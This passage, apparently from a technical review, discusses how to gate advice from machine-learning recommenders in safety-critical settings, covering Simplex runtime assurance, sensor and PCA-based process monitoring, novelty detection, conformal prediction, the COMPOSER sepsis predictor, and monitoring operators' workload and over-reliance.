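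The developers also had to decide how late the backup should take over. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and began a recovery when they felt they had to. From this the developers derived the rule that an automatic recovery counts as free of nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for a verified backup, which is difficult to build for many complex systems. The advanced controller passes its command to an unverified backup planner, which extends it into a sequence of commands meant to keep the system safe indefinitely, for example by landing a drone. A trusted decision module then tests the whole sequence against a model of the system. If the sequence passes, the module stores it and executes the first command.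 If it fails or the test takes too long, the module executes the next command from the last sequence that passed.

The system starts with a safe plan in store, and the module replaces it only with another safe one, so a safe plan is always available whatever the two controllers produce. The proof of this requires an accurate model of the system, a correct decision module and that initial plan. It would also hold for a module that rejected every new plan, so Mehmood and colleagues prove separately that the advanced controller keeps control throughout if its commands are always recoverable and the other controller and the module work optimally. In a simulation with 15 F-16s crossing a circle, neural networks flying the aircraft unchecked caused a collision. With the architecture in place, the aircraft stayed 1,500 feet apart.

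### What is lost when the output is advice

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice called out "altitude" and then "pull up", while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The advice was good, but he could not act on it. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, as Hobbs and colleagues recount.

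The Simplex proofs assume that the decision module chooses every command the machine receives. An advisory gate lacks that control because it determines only what appears on a screen. The operator may ignore a sound recommendation or take the action that the gate withheld.

Delay weakens the guarantee further. A Simplex monitor tests a command that the machine will execute at once, but an operator may take ten minutes to follow a recommendation, and by then the test result may no longer hold. Designers can give each recommendation an expiry time and test it over the whole period until then, or repeat the test when the operator acts. Both measures reduce the problem, but the gate still cannot control the operator's other actions.

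The most serious loss compared with a Simplex switch is the verified backup. A Simplex switch replaces a rejected command with a safe one, whereas closing an advisory gate prevents bad advice but does not by itself keep the process safe. The process continues as before, and the operator has less help. That may be acceptable for a plant in steady operation, but not for a reactor that is heating up or a patient who is bleeding, where there is no equivalent to landing a drone.

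For these reasons, the Simplex safety proof does not carry over to advice. *ADMITBench* borrows Simplex's separation between an untrusted model and an independent evaluator, but explicitly does not claim its formal guarantees. The case for an advisory gate must rest on evidence of how often it stops bad advice and how often it blocks good advice.

A system can still use both. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose that large general-purpose models should assist with perception and planning, but leave direct control of the machine to a Simplex layer with a verified safe controller. In a plant with an automatic shutdown system, that system could still step in if bad advice got past both the gate and the operator. The gate's purpose is then to make such shutdowns rarer.

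### Why the gate should be independent

In any of the four positions, a gate is useful only if it still works when the recommender is wrong. The basic design rule is that the two should not share a model or sensors. Suppose faults cause bad advice in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and the gate misses 1 in 100 of those. If the misses are unrelated to the faults, bad advice gets through in 1 of every 100,000 cases. If one fault in ten also disables the gate, the figure rises to about 11 in 100,000. Lowering the gate's miss rate would then hardly help, because about 10 of those 11 failures come from faults that also disable the gate.

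If a gate uses the recommender's own language model to check whether the advice is safe, the model is likely to repeat any mistake in the advice in different words. Simplex avoids this by testing only what the advanced controller's command would do, regardless of how the controller works.

The gate's sensors should be separate too, like the radio altimeter behind TCAS II's altitude limits. The planned CERN assistant would be less independent, because both the assistant and the check on its commands rely on the control system for the detector's state. An outdated status could lead the assistant to propose a reset and the check to allow it. Where separate sensors are impractical, a monitor like the one Hobbs and colleagues describe for runtime assurance can at least look for signals that have failed or stopped updating. Without such a monitor, a faulty navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll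 an F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground.

A shared simulator is easier to overlook. Hassouna and colleagues used the same simulator to produce their model's training examples and to check its proposals. That is reasonable in a competition, where the simulated grid is the only grid. On a real grid, if the simulator had the wrong capacity for a line, the model could learn to favour changes that overload that line, and the check would approve them.

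Separate software modules do not guarantee independence. For HYDRA, Spotorno and colleagues call for an analysis of failures that could come from shared sensors, data preparation, hardware, training data or development tools. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the untrusted controllers on dedicated hardware, so that a crash in one cannot take down the decision module's operating system.

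## Monitoring the process and the data

Monitors of the process and its data range from a comparison between two pressure gauges to a statistical test on a patient's whole record.

| Monitor | Input | Computation | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode and sensor checks | Equipment status, single readings and their time stamps | Comparison with fixed limits or a second sensor | The current mode, and "valid" or "invalid" for each reading | Slow drift in a lone sensor, and faults that affect all sensors alike |
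| Statistical process monitoring | All the plant's readings at one moment | Distance from normal operation | Two numbers, T² and Q, each with a limit | Faults that resemble normal variation |
| Novelty detection | The recommender's input | Comparison with past cases | "Familiar" or "unfamiliar" | Wrong data that look familiar |

### Modes and sensor checks

A mode monitor sorts the plant's condition into a few named states, each with its own list of permitted advice. The simulated chemical plant in *OperAItor* has three modes. It runs in *normal* mode until a statistical monitor confirms a fault or a protective interlock latches, then switches to *upset* mode. An interlock is an automatic rule, such as one that stops the heating at high pressure. A plant shutdown puts it in *emergency* mode, where one of the framework's action checks forbids set-point changes. Such lists are easy to audit,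 but the mode can lag behind events. In one test the statistical monitor took 8.5 minutes to confirm a fault, during which a plant with no latched interlock would still count as normal.

Sensor checks mark each reading as usable or not. The simplest is a *range check*, which rejects readings outside the sensor's valid range. Many industrial transmitters signal the bottom of their range with a current of 4 milliamps, so a cut wire, which carries no current, can't be mistaken for a true reading of zero. A *rate check* rejects changes that are too fast to be real.

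In the OperAItor plant, reactor pressure is normally 3.0 bar, and one simulated fault makes the sensor read 1.2 bar low. The resulting reading of 1.8 bar might pass a range check, because it is a possible pressure. A rate check would catch the error if the reading fell by 1.2 bar within half a minute, since this reactor's pressure took 33 minutes to settle after an ordinary set-point change. But if the same error developed over a month, at 0.04 bar a day, no sensible rate limit would catch it. A frozen sensor passes both checks, so designers may add a test for readings that do not vary at all.

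Comparing redundant sensors can reveal slow drift, but someone has to choose the tolerance. In the earlier reactor example, the gate closed when two pressure sensors differed by more than 0.3 bar. If random noise in each sensor has a standard deviation of 0.1 bar, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.14 bar. Two healthy sensors will then differ by more than 0.3 bar in about 3.4% of readings. At two readings a minute, that is nearly 100 false alarms a day. A tolerance of 0.5 bar cuts this to about one a day but lets a drift of 0.4 bar go unnoticed for much longer.

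A third sensor shows which reading differs from the other two. With readings of 9.5, 11.0 and 11.1 bar, the gate can use the middle value and continue to allow advice while a technician inspects the first sensor. This fails if two sensors share a blocked pipe, because their wrong readings will agree and the gate will treat the correct one as faulty. In OperAItor, the interlocks use the simulator's true pressure, so a biased sensor cannot affect them. A real plant has no direct access to the true pressure, so it needs separate protective sensors.

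Hospital data are harder to check for age, because a blood test may be a day old and still be the best evidence available. COMPOSER is a neural network that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs. It keeps the last result for each variable until a new one arrives, and gives it less weight as it ages. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, give the weight as

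weight = 2 × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α² × hours ÷ 24)))

Training sets α separately for each variable. With α = 1, a fresh result has a weight of 1, a day-old result 0.54 and a two-day-old result 0.24.

COMPOSER expresses each value relative to the average, so giving a value less weight moves it towards the average. An alarming result from two days ago therefore looks almost normal, although the patient may be no better. Shashikumar and colleagues warn that missing data can produce a low risk score and false reassurance. A validity monitor could instead mark the old result as expired, and the gate could then require a new test before releasing advice that depends on that result.

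### T² and Q

Checks on single readings miss faults in which each value looks ordinary and only the combination is wrong. Statistical process monitoring looks for these. Its standard tool, *principal component analysis* (PCA), learns from normal operation how readings move together. In a reactor, for instance, pressure and temperature may rise and fall as a pair. PCA keeps the few patterns that account for most of the variation, and the monitor then calculates two numbers for each new set of readings:

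T² = Σ (amount of pattern k)² ÷ (usual variance of pattern k)

Q = Σ (actual reading − reading reconstructed from the patterns)²

*Hotelling's T²* measures how far the plant has moved from its normal position along its usual patterns, and it can be large even when the readings still fit together. Q, or the *squared prediction error*, measures what those patterns cannot reproduce, so it is large when the readings no longer fit together.

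A reactor might have only two signals, pressure and temperature, with a correlation of 0.9. The monitor keeps one pattern, in which they rise together. The table gives each reading in standard deviations from its average, with limits that normal operation exceeds 1% of the time.

| Situation | Pressure | Temperature | T² (limit 6.6) | Q (limit 0.66) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor running hot | +3 | +3 | 9.5 | 0 |
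| Pressure sensor reading low | −2 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

In the second row, neither reading is alarming. The temperature is average, and a healthy reactor's pressure is at least this far from average about one time in 20. But the closest match on the pattern is −1 for both, which leaves errors of −1 and +1. Their squares add up to a Q of 2.0, three times the limit. T² barely changes because the movement along the pattern is small. A biased sensor shows up first in Q because it changes one reading but not the related ones.

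*Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) recommends using T² and Q together, since each covers what the other misses. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) notes that they can also be combined into a single index. This makes the gate simpler, but the index alone doesn't show which statistic is high. High Q with normal T² is a reason to suspect the data, while high T² with normal Q suggests that the plant itself has changed.

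### OperAItor's fault detector

OperAItor's monitor uses 42 signals: 34 measurements from the reactor and distillation column, and the outputs of the plant's eight controllers. The controller outputs matter because a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a tank's liquid level may stay constant only because a valve has opened much further than usual.

The developers fitted the PCA model to 3,040 samples from about 25 hours of simulated normal operation. These included random disturbances and steady running at 70% and 85% throughput. Without the reduced-throughput samples, the monitor might have treated a planned cut in production as a fault. The model keeps 23 patterns, which account for 95.6% of the variation.

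For each statistic, the developers calculated one 99% limit from theory and another from the training data, and used the larger. The limits were 67.9 for T² and 5.07 for Q. The theoretical limits, which assume normally distributed data, were 42.1 and 4.78, and the one for T² would have been much too low for this plant.

The monitor confirms a fault when either statistic exceeds its limit in three consecutive samples. Samples arrive every half minute, or 2,880 a day, so a limit that 1% of normal samples exceed would produce about 29 single exceedances a day. If these were independent, three in a row would happen about once a year. Plant readings change slowly, though, so exceedances tend to cluster and the real rate would be higher.

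The rule causes a delay because the third sample comes a minute after the first. The developers tested four faults, once each. The table compares each fault's detection time with the time to a plant stop in separate simulations where nobody intervened.

| Fault | Time to confirmation | Time to plant stop |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor pressure sensor reads low | 1.0 min | 187.5 min |
| Condenser loses most of its cooling | 1.5 min | 13.2 min |
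| Reflux pump stops | 2.0 min | 6.9 min |
| Hydrogen vent valve gradually loses capacity | 8.5 min | 167.8 min |

The monitor detected the sensor fault in about the minimum time the rule allows. The valve fault took longest to detect because the valve's capacity fell over ten minutes, and the pressure had to move far enough before the monitor could register a change. The valve fault still left more than two and a half hours to act, while the pump failure left less than five minutes. A detection delay matters more the faster the process deteriorates. It also affects anyone who receives advice in the meantime, because a gate that depends on this monitor stays open until the fault is confirmed.

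As expected from the two-signal example, Q rose first after the sensor fault. The larger rise in T² came roughly half an hour later, as the false reading affected the controllers. A pressure controller that receives a reading of 1.8 bar instead of 3.0 will restrict the hydrogen vent, and the true pressure will then climb. By the time T² responds to a biased sensor, the plant's actual state has changed. A gate that closes in response to Q can stop advice based on the false reading before that happens.

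High Q does not prove that a sensor is at fault. OperAItor ranks the signals by how much each contributes to T² and Q. The pressure reading dominated in the sensor test, but a restricted vent can produce similar early symptoms. A rule-based diagnosis ranked a true fault first in 14 of 20 fault scenarios, compared with 15 for the language model GPT-5 nano and 18 for GPT-5 mini. All three methods had a true fault among their top three guesses every time.

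Not knowing the cause makes it harder to decide what the gate should do. If the gate closed at every confirmed fault, operators would lose the adviser when they most needed it. In the first of OperAItor's two test protocols, a confirmed fault starts the advisory agents. One compromise is to use the ranking of signals to withhold only the advice that depends on a suspect reading.

OperAItor's monitor also estimates how soon a reading will reach an alarm or protective limit:

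time left = distance to the limit ÷ rate of approach

The time to a limit is the remaining margin divided by the rate of change, the same form as tau in TCAS II. If reactor pressure is 3.6 bar and rising by 0.05 bar a minute, it will reach the 4.0-bar interlock in 8 minutes at that rate. The developers treat the figure as a short-term indicator and have not validated it as a forecast. A controller or an operator may change the rate at any moment.

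Detection may be much slower or less reliable outside a simulator. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) describes a benchmark of 30 detection methods, 26 of them based on deep learning, on the Tennessee Eastman process (a standard simulated plant) and two pilot plants. Average scores on the real plants were far below those commonly published for the simulator. No method was consistently best, and the ranking changed with the metric and the scenario. The paper also cites work in which PCA detected a high share of attacks on industrial control systems when the data were suitably prepared. A plant with an older PCA monitor therefore has no clear reason to replace it with a neural network.

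### Inputs unlike the training data

T² and Q measure how far the plant is from its own normal operation, while a novelty detector measures how far the present case is from the recommender's training data. These measures can disagree. A pump failure is abnormal for the plant, but the training data may include hundreds of similar failures. The plant may also run normally on a new grade of feedstock that is absent from the training data.

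The adviser may still be confident. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, a 2026 paper on software that classifies tumours from DNA, warns that a tumour type absent from the training data may still get a high-confidence label. (OOD stands for *out of distribution*, the usual term for inputs unlike the training data.)

Some designs use several signals at once. A 2026 chest X-ray system, *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness*, calculates four scores to catch inputs such as a limb X-ray uploaded by mistake. Three come from the classifier's outputs: its highest probability, the spread of its probabilities, and an "energy" score based on the numbers behind them. The fourth is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image lies from a set of reference images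 after allowing for their usual variation. T² is the same kind of distance, calculated on plant readings. The Mahalanobis score is the closest of the four to a separate monitor, but it relies on features the classifier has learned, so it will miss anything the classifier has learned to ignore.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to put a margin around its next prediction. Suppose an adviser has predicted reactor pressure after 19 set-point changes, and its two largest errors were 0.7 and 0.5 bar. If the next case is like the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to take any place when all 20 errors are ranked by size. It therefore has an 18-in-20 chance, or 90%, of being no larger than 0.5 bar. A prediction of 10.8 bar then comes with a range of 10.3 to 11.3 bar, which is below a 12-bar limit.

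The method works with any model, though a poor model has larger errors and so gets a wider range. It relies on *exchangeability*, which means that the 20 cases would be equally likely to occur in any order. This assumption fails in the earlier reactor example because all 19 past errors came from a working pressure sensor, which then drifted to read 1.5 bar low. Today's true pressure would be 12.3 bar, 1 bar above the top of the range, and the calculation would not reveal this.

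Weighted and adaptive versions of conformal prediction can relax the assumption. Spotorno and colleagues point out that a change of operating regime can still violate the conditions these versions need, so they keep HYDRA's fallback monitor separate from any conformal guarantee.

Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% is an average over all cases. Suppose 90% of set-point changes happen in steady running and 10% during start-up. If the range is right in 95% of the steady cases, it can be right in only 45% of start-ups and still average 90%. For a gate, the start-ups may be the cases that matter. Engineers can calculate a separate margin for each mode if they have enough past cases in each.

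A subtler problem is that related cases can provide less information than the same number of independent ones. *PathoSafe*, a 2026 design for a cheap portable microscope that detects pathogens offline, includes a threshold for rejecting unfamiliar images. It calibrates the threshold, then corrects the statistical guarantee to use the slide, rather than the image, as the unit. Images from one slide share the same stain and preparation, so 1,000 images from 20 slides may provide little more information about the next slide than 20 independent cases would. The same applies to plant readings taken half a minute apart.

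Ranking can also test whether a case is unfamiliar, if each case is scored by how much it differs from the others instead of by its error. Suppose only two of 99 reference cases score higher than the new one. The new case then ranks third among 100, so its *p-value* is 0.03 and a gate with a threshold of 0.05 would close. If 11 reference cases had scored higher, the p-value would be 0.12 and the gate would stay open.

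As long as conditions have not changed, this test wrongly rejects at most 5% of cases. This limits false closures but not missed ones, such as when the drifting sensor gave a familiar-looking reading of 9.5 bar.

### How COMPOSER rejects unfamiliar patients

COMPOSER applies this kind of test to hospital patients every hour:

1. It collects 40 clinical variables, such as heart rate, blood-test results and age, and reduces the weight of old measurements.
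2. A neural network compresses them into a shorter list of numbers.
3. The system compares this list with two reference sets from the training data, one from hours with sepsis and one from hours without.
4. For each set, it calculates a p-value: the share of reference cases that are at least as unlike the rest as the new case is.
5. If either p-value is above 0.05, a second network produces a risk score. Otherwise the result is *indeterminate* and the patient gets no score for that hour.

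If there were only one reference set, made up mostly of patients without sepsis, sepsis itself might look unfamiliar. Having two sets also let the developers control the rejection rate for each group separately, and the developers put more emphasis on not missing sepsis than on avoiding false alarms.

Shashikumar and colleagues developed and tested COMPOSER on 515,720 patients from two American hospital systems. In intensive care, it labelled 24.6–27.8% of hours without sepsis and 12.4–13.9% of hours with sepsis as indeterminate. In emergency departments, it did so for 13.6–16.1% of hours without sepsis and 6.5–9.9% of hours with sepsis. A median of 1.1% of septic patients had every septic hour labelled indeterminate.

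All these hourly rates exceed the 5% that the threshold might suggest. One reason is that the reference sets are not random samples of patients. The developers selected cases by how much data was missing and how well the model predicted them, using the cut-offs that gave the best performance. This selection may make the detector more useful, but it also means that new patients are not exchangeable with the reference cases, so the 5% guarantee no longer applies. The detector also uses the same compressed data as the predictor, so if the compression discards the sign that a patient is unusual, both will miss it.

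COMPOSER gave far fewer false alarms than a plain two-layer neural network. In intensive care at the second hospital system, the rate was 0.043 per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for the plain network. In a 20-bed unit, that is just under one false alarm an hour instead of about six. Shashikumar and colleagues credit the indeterminate label for reductions of 77–85%, but they compared whole models, which does not isolate the label's effect. COMPOSER rejected only about a quarter of the non-septic hours in intensive care, so rejection alone could explain an 85% reduction only if most of the false alarms fell in those hours.

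Shashikumar and colleagues suggest that hospitals track the rejection rate weekly or monthly and review or retune the model when the rate changes. For example, a new laboratory machine might make many patients' results look slightly unusual at once, which is easier to see in the overall rate than in any one patient's results.

### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

In December 2022, two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health began using COMPOSER to alert nurses to possible sepsis. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after. When a patient's risk score passed the threshold, an alert appeared as the nurse opened the chart. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month, and nurses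 said in more than half of their responses that they would notify a doctor immediately.

| Outcome | Before | Expected without COMPOSER | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Increase in organ-failure score over 72 hours | 3.71 | 3.71 | 3.56 |

The expected figures come from a statistical model of earlier trends, adjusted for factors including season, patient numbers, age and severity of illness. The estimated fall in the death rate is 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 lives over five months. The observed fall was 0.8 points, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the model's forecast that the death rate would otherwise have risen. A rise is plausible because the period ran from December to April and sepsis outcomes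 tend to be worse in winter.

The study was not randomised, and it had no control department working without COMPOSER over the same months. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. In *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024) suggest that patients at the other, a specialist referral centre, may have had illnesses that earlier treatment could not overcome. They also point out that staff may have followed the alerts more closely because they knew they were being observed. Boussina and colleagues did not examine patients who turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they did not need.

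Even if the whole benefit is real, it comes from the predictor, the alert, the staff training and the novelty detector together. Preparation took about six months and included surveys of nurses and a silent trial in which doctors reviewed the output before any nurse saw it. The team also tracked the median of every input on a dashboard and checked the model's accuracy every two weeks. Isolating the detector's contribution would require a trial of the same predictor and alerts with and without the indeterminate label.

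*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system for early sepsis prediction* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes COMPOSER-LLM, a version of the system that gathers more evidence when the prediction is uncertain. It still sends an alert at once when the risk score is above 0.75. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the clinical notes for signs and symptoms, and a separate calculation ranks sepsis against conditions that resemble it. The system then sends an alert only if severe sepsis ranks in the top five and the language model finds a suspicion of bacterial infection.

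In a prospective test on 754 emergency visits, COMPOSER and COMPOSER-LLM both detected 70.8% of sepsis cases. The share of alerts that were correct rose from 25.1% with COMPOSER to 58.2% with COMPOSER-LLM, and false alarms fell by about three-quarters, to 0.0086 per patient-hour. Two doctors who reviewed 50 false alarms agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time, so many of those alerts were probably still useful.

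Some of the gain may come from the thresholds, because COMPOSER alone sent alerts at 0.6. Sepsis was also about twice as common in this group as in the emergency patients at the hospital where Shashikumar and colleagues first developed COMPOSER. Where sepsis is less common, a smaller share of alerts would be correct. The language-model check also shares a weakness with abstention. It runs only when the score is close to the threshold, so a wrong score of 0.9 reaches the nurse without it.

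## Monitoring the person who receives the advice

Sound advice can still do harm if the person receiving it is too busy to check it or would have decided better alone. Some designs therefore treat the person's condition as part of the operating state. They may measure the person's physiological signals or workload, or use past decisions to predict whether the person is likely to err on the current case without help.

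| Signal | What designers infer | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Sustained effort or stress | Slow to respond, and exercise or caffeine can also raise it |
| Skin conductance | Arousal | Does not distinguish effort from alarm |
| Gaze and blinking | Attention or fatigue | Needs a camera or eye tracker |
| Response time and mouse movement | Hesitation | Appears only once the person is struggling |
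| Task load, such as the number of ships nearby | Demands on the crew | Same value for a rested and an exhausted operator |
| Past decisions | Chance of an error on this case | Needs many cases with known outcomes |

When monitoring shows that a person is in a poor state to make decisions, it isn't obvious whether the system should give or withhold advice, as with an overloaded power grid. Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad*, cite research in which radiologists scanned images less systematically as they became mentally fatigued. A tired radiologist may gain more from a correct suggestion but be less likely to notice a wrong one.

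Some systems respond to high workload by sending the person less information. In an interview with Avionics (2005), Lieutenant Commander Dylan Schmorrow described software that held back low- and medium-priority messages while a soldier was concentrating, but still delivered urgent ones. Other systems respond by helping more, an approach known as *adaptive aiding*. The right choice depends on whether the help reduces the person's work. Automation that takes over a task usually reduces it, but a recommendation that takes five minutes to check may not.

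### Measuring workload

An early experiment in 2007 tested adaptive aiding on a task with uninhabited aircraft. A neural network used the operators' physiological signals to detect high and low workload in real time, and automation assisted them when workload was high. The operators performed significantly better than with no aid or with aid at random times, so the timing mattered. They improved more when the researchers set the trigger for each operator separately instead of using a group average. The aid was automation, though, and operators may respond differently to advice that they have to read and judge.

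A system can also use performance as the trigger. In an experiment on supervising several uninhabited vehicles, automation switched on when an operator's accuracy at noticing changes fell below a threshold. Operators noticed more changes and had a lower workload than with automation that was always on. This approach needs no body sensors, but the operator gets help only after performance has dropped.

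Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, used physiological signals to time help from a language model. Thirty-two people answered general-knowledge questions while electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance and the browser recorded mouse movements. (Heart measures usually need more than a minute to reflect mental effort, which is too slow for single questions.) The system made two estimates of mental load, one from each signal, and used the higher:

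load = max(estimate from skin conductance, estimate from mouse movement)

The system offered an explanation when the load exceeded a threshold. The threshold started at 12 and changed after every question. It fell by 4 if the person answered wrongly without being offered help, and rose by 4 if the person declined help and answered correctly. Other outcomes changed it by less.

Accuracy rose from 41% to 62% compared with the control conditions, and the rate at which the system missed a need for help fell from 50.9% to 22.9%. In one control condition the threshold moved in the opposite direction, and in the other it moved at random. All three conditions used the same sensors and the same starting model, so the gain came from how the system adjusted the threshold. The experiment can't show how much the electrodes contributed, and it had no condition in which people simply asked for help. The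 adjustment also requires the system to know immediately whether each answer was right, which is easy in a quiz but rarely possible in a clinic.

A signal may also change its meaning once advice is available. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) compared programmers who worked with and without AI. A higher baseline level of skin conductance was associated with better performance only when programmers worked without AI. Frequent blinking in the middle of the task was associated with better performance without AI but worse performance with it. A gate trained on these signals from unaided work could therefore become inaccurate as soon as it allows advice through.

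Monitoring that works in the laboratory may also not work in real operations. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) warns that models built on simple tasks may miss the lapses in *situation awareness* that complex modern systems cause. Situation awareness covers what operators perceive, how well they understand it and whether they can anticipate what comes next.

Even a monitor that works well can raise many false alarms if overload is rare. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite laboratory work in which body-worn and eye-tracking sensors estimated load with more than 90% accuracy. Suppose a monitor is right 90% of the time whether or not the operator is overloaded, and the operator is overloaded for 50 of every 1,000 minutes. The monitor would correctly flag 45 of those minutes as overload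 and wrongly flag 95 others, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

### Estimating load from the situation

Conklin and colleagues propose to estimate load without touching the operator. Their example is a submarine technician who monitors cybersecurity alerts on top of other duties. They cite a survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not act on 67% of them.

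The submarine already records what its crew is doing. Under the proposed rules, workload counts as high if the submarine is at periscope depth, is tracking more than 15 other vessels, or has made at least three manoeuvres in the past hour. When workload is high, the software handles more of the low-value alerts itself. For the rest, it shows the technician only the most important steps of its reasoning.

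High load doesn't always justify fewer alerts, because cyber exposure may also be high when the crew is busy. The proposal is therefore to estimate exposure separately from load, using activity on communication links and other external connections. During torpedo evasion with no outside connection, load is high but exposure is low, so minor alerts can wait. When exposure is high, the threshold for alerting the technician falls, however busy the crew is.

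These rules are untested, and Conklin and colleagues describe the link between the submarine's situation and human performance as a hypothesis. The rules estimate load for the whole room, so they would count a technician who had barely slept as lightly loaded on a quiet night, when fatigue may be the main risk.

### Predicting who needs advice

A model fitted to past decisions requires no physiological measurement at all. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built one for a task in which people estimate the risk that a criminal defendant will break the terms of release before trial. It works as follows:

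1. The person reads about the defendant and gives a first estimate.
2. A risk algorithm calculates its own estimate.
3. A separate model uses the description and both estimates to predict whether the algorithm is more accurate than the person.
4. If so, the person sees the algorithm's estimate and may revise the first answer. Otherwise the first answer stands.

The separate model learned from 6,250 earlier estimates that 250 people made about defendants whose outcomes were known. Unlike learning to defer, this method always leaves the decision with the person.

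Noti and Chen tested it with 1,096 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each judged 50 defendants. In the table, timing is correct if advice appears when the algorithm is more accurate than the person's first estimate and stays hidden otherwise. The score is 1 minus the average error. The last column gives the share of defendants who broke their terms but whom participants had rated low-risk.

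| When advice appeared | Correct timing | Score | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.560 | 36.3% |
| Always, after the first estimate | 42.0% | 0.578 | 41.8% |
| At random | 58.4% | 0.578 | 43.6% |
| When the learned policy chose | 74.1% | 0.622 | 51.4% |
| With perfect timing | 100% | 0.653 | 37.5% |

The learned policy scored better than every alternative except perfect timing, which requires knowing each outcome in advance. With it, people did about as well as the algorithm alone, scoring slightly better on this measure and slightly worse on one that penalises large errors more.

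The policy still made many timing errors. It gave advice in 37.0% of cases, and advice would have helped in 37.5%. Together with the 74.1% accuracy, these figures imply that it withheld about a third of the useful advice (false closures) and that about a third of the advice it gave was no better than the person's own answer (missed closures).

The last column shows that participants with the learned policy missed more than half of the violations, although they wrongly rated only 22.9% of harmless defendants as high-risk, compared with 38.0% when advice always appeared. The training gave equal weight to every case in which the algorithm was closer to the truth than the person, whether the person had overestimated or underestimated the risk. In a hospital, where a missed emergency usually does more harm than a false alarm, designers would have to give missed emergencies more weight.

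*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) adds a prediction of whether the person will accept the advice. Its algorithm, TeamRules, gives advice only if one of its rules covers the case and the person is at least 50% likely to accept. This avoids spending time on advice the person would probably reject. But a fixed limit of 50% doesn't account for the stakes. A warning that takes ten seconds to read and might save a patient is worth giving even if the doctor is only 30% likely to accept it.

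### Time pressure

Time pressure is easier to measure than stress, since the system often has access to the deadline. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) studied its effect in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using logic puzzles in which online participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior but acceptable one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. *Over-reliance* was the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that participants followed.

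In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes with or without timers on the screen. Some saw the recommendation with the puzzle, and others had to answer before seeing it.

| Help | Score without / with timers | Over-reliance without / with timers | Seconds per puzzle without / with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 / 0.51 | – | 86 / 44 |
| Advice with the puzzle | 0.77 / 0.74 | 41% / 59% | 76 / 41 |
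| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 / 0.76 | 36% / 44% | 79 / 55 |

The scores suggest keeping the gate open when people are rushed, despite the rise from 41% to 59%. Showing advice with the puzzle raised the score by 0.11 without timers and by 0.23 with them, because unaided performance fell so far under time pressure. In this task, withholding all advice under pressure would have prevented some copied errors but caused many more unaided ones. Asking for a first answer kept the score high with less over-reliance, but it took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, which is too long for a pilot who has five seconds to respond to TCAS II.

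In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without timers. Over-reliance did not rise significantly, but people who had worked under time pressure kept working quickly after the timers disappeared. A gate that used only the current deadline might therefore treat them as unhurried too soon.

Swaroop and colleagues also found that over-reliance in the first half of a session predicted over-reliance in the second, while personality questionnaires predicted it only weakly. In an exploratory analysis of rushed participants, the over-reliant half scored 70% on hard puzzles when they had to answer before seeing advice and 55% when advice came with the puzzle. The other half scored about the same either way. This suggests asking only over-reliant people to answer first, but the study didn't test a system that adapted to each person. Outside puzzles, a system can measure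 over-reliance only later, once it has data on which of its recommendations were wrong.

### Does selective advice reduce over-reliance?

Supporters of selective advice argue that people stop paying attention to constant advice or start to imitate it. Noti and Chen found some evidence for both. Participants who always received advice adopted it exactly in 30.5% of the cases where they had first disagreed, compared with 73.5% under the learned policy. Those who always received it also almost stopped estimating zero risk, which the algorithm never did. Under the learned policy, participants kept estimating zero risk about as often as people without advice, and these estimates were more accurate than their estimates on average.

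The stronger response to rare advice, which Noti and Chen call the *scarcity effect*, may also lead people to follow bad advice more readily. In the puzzle experiment without timers, participants over-relied more on advice shown with the puzzle when they received it only some of the time. This difference disappeared with timers. Selective advice can expose people to fewer errors, but it doesn't make them more critical of the errors that get through, so the accuracy of the gate becomes more important.

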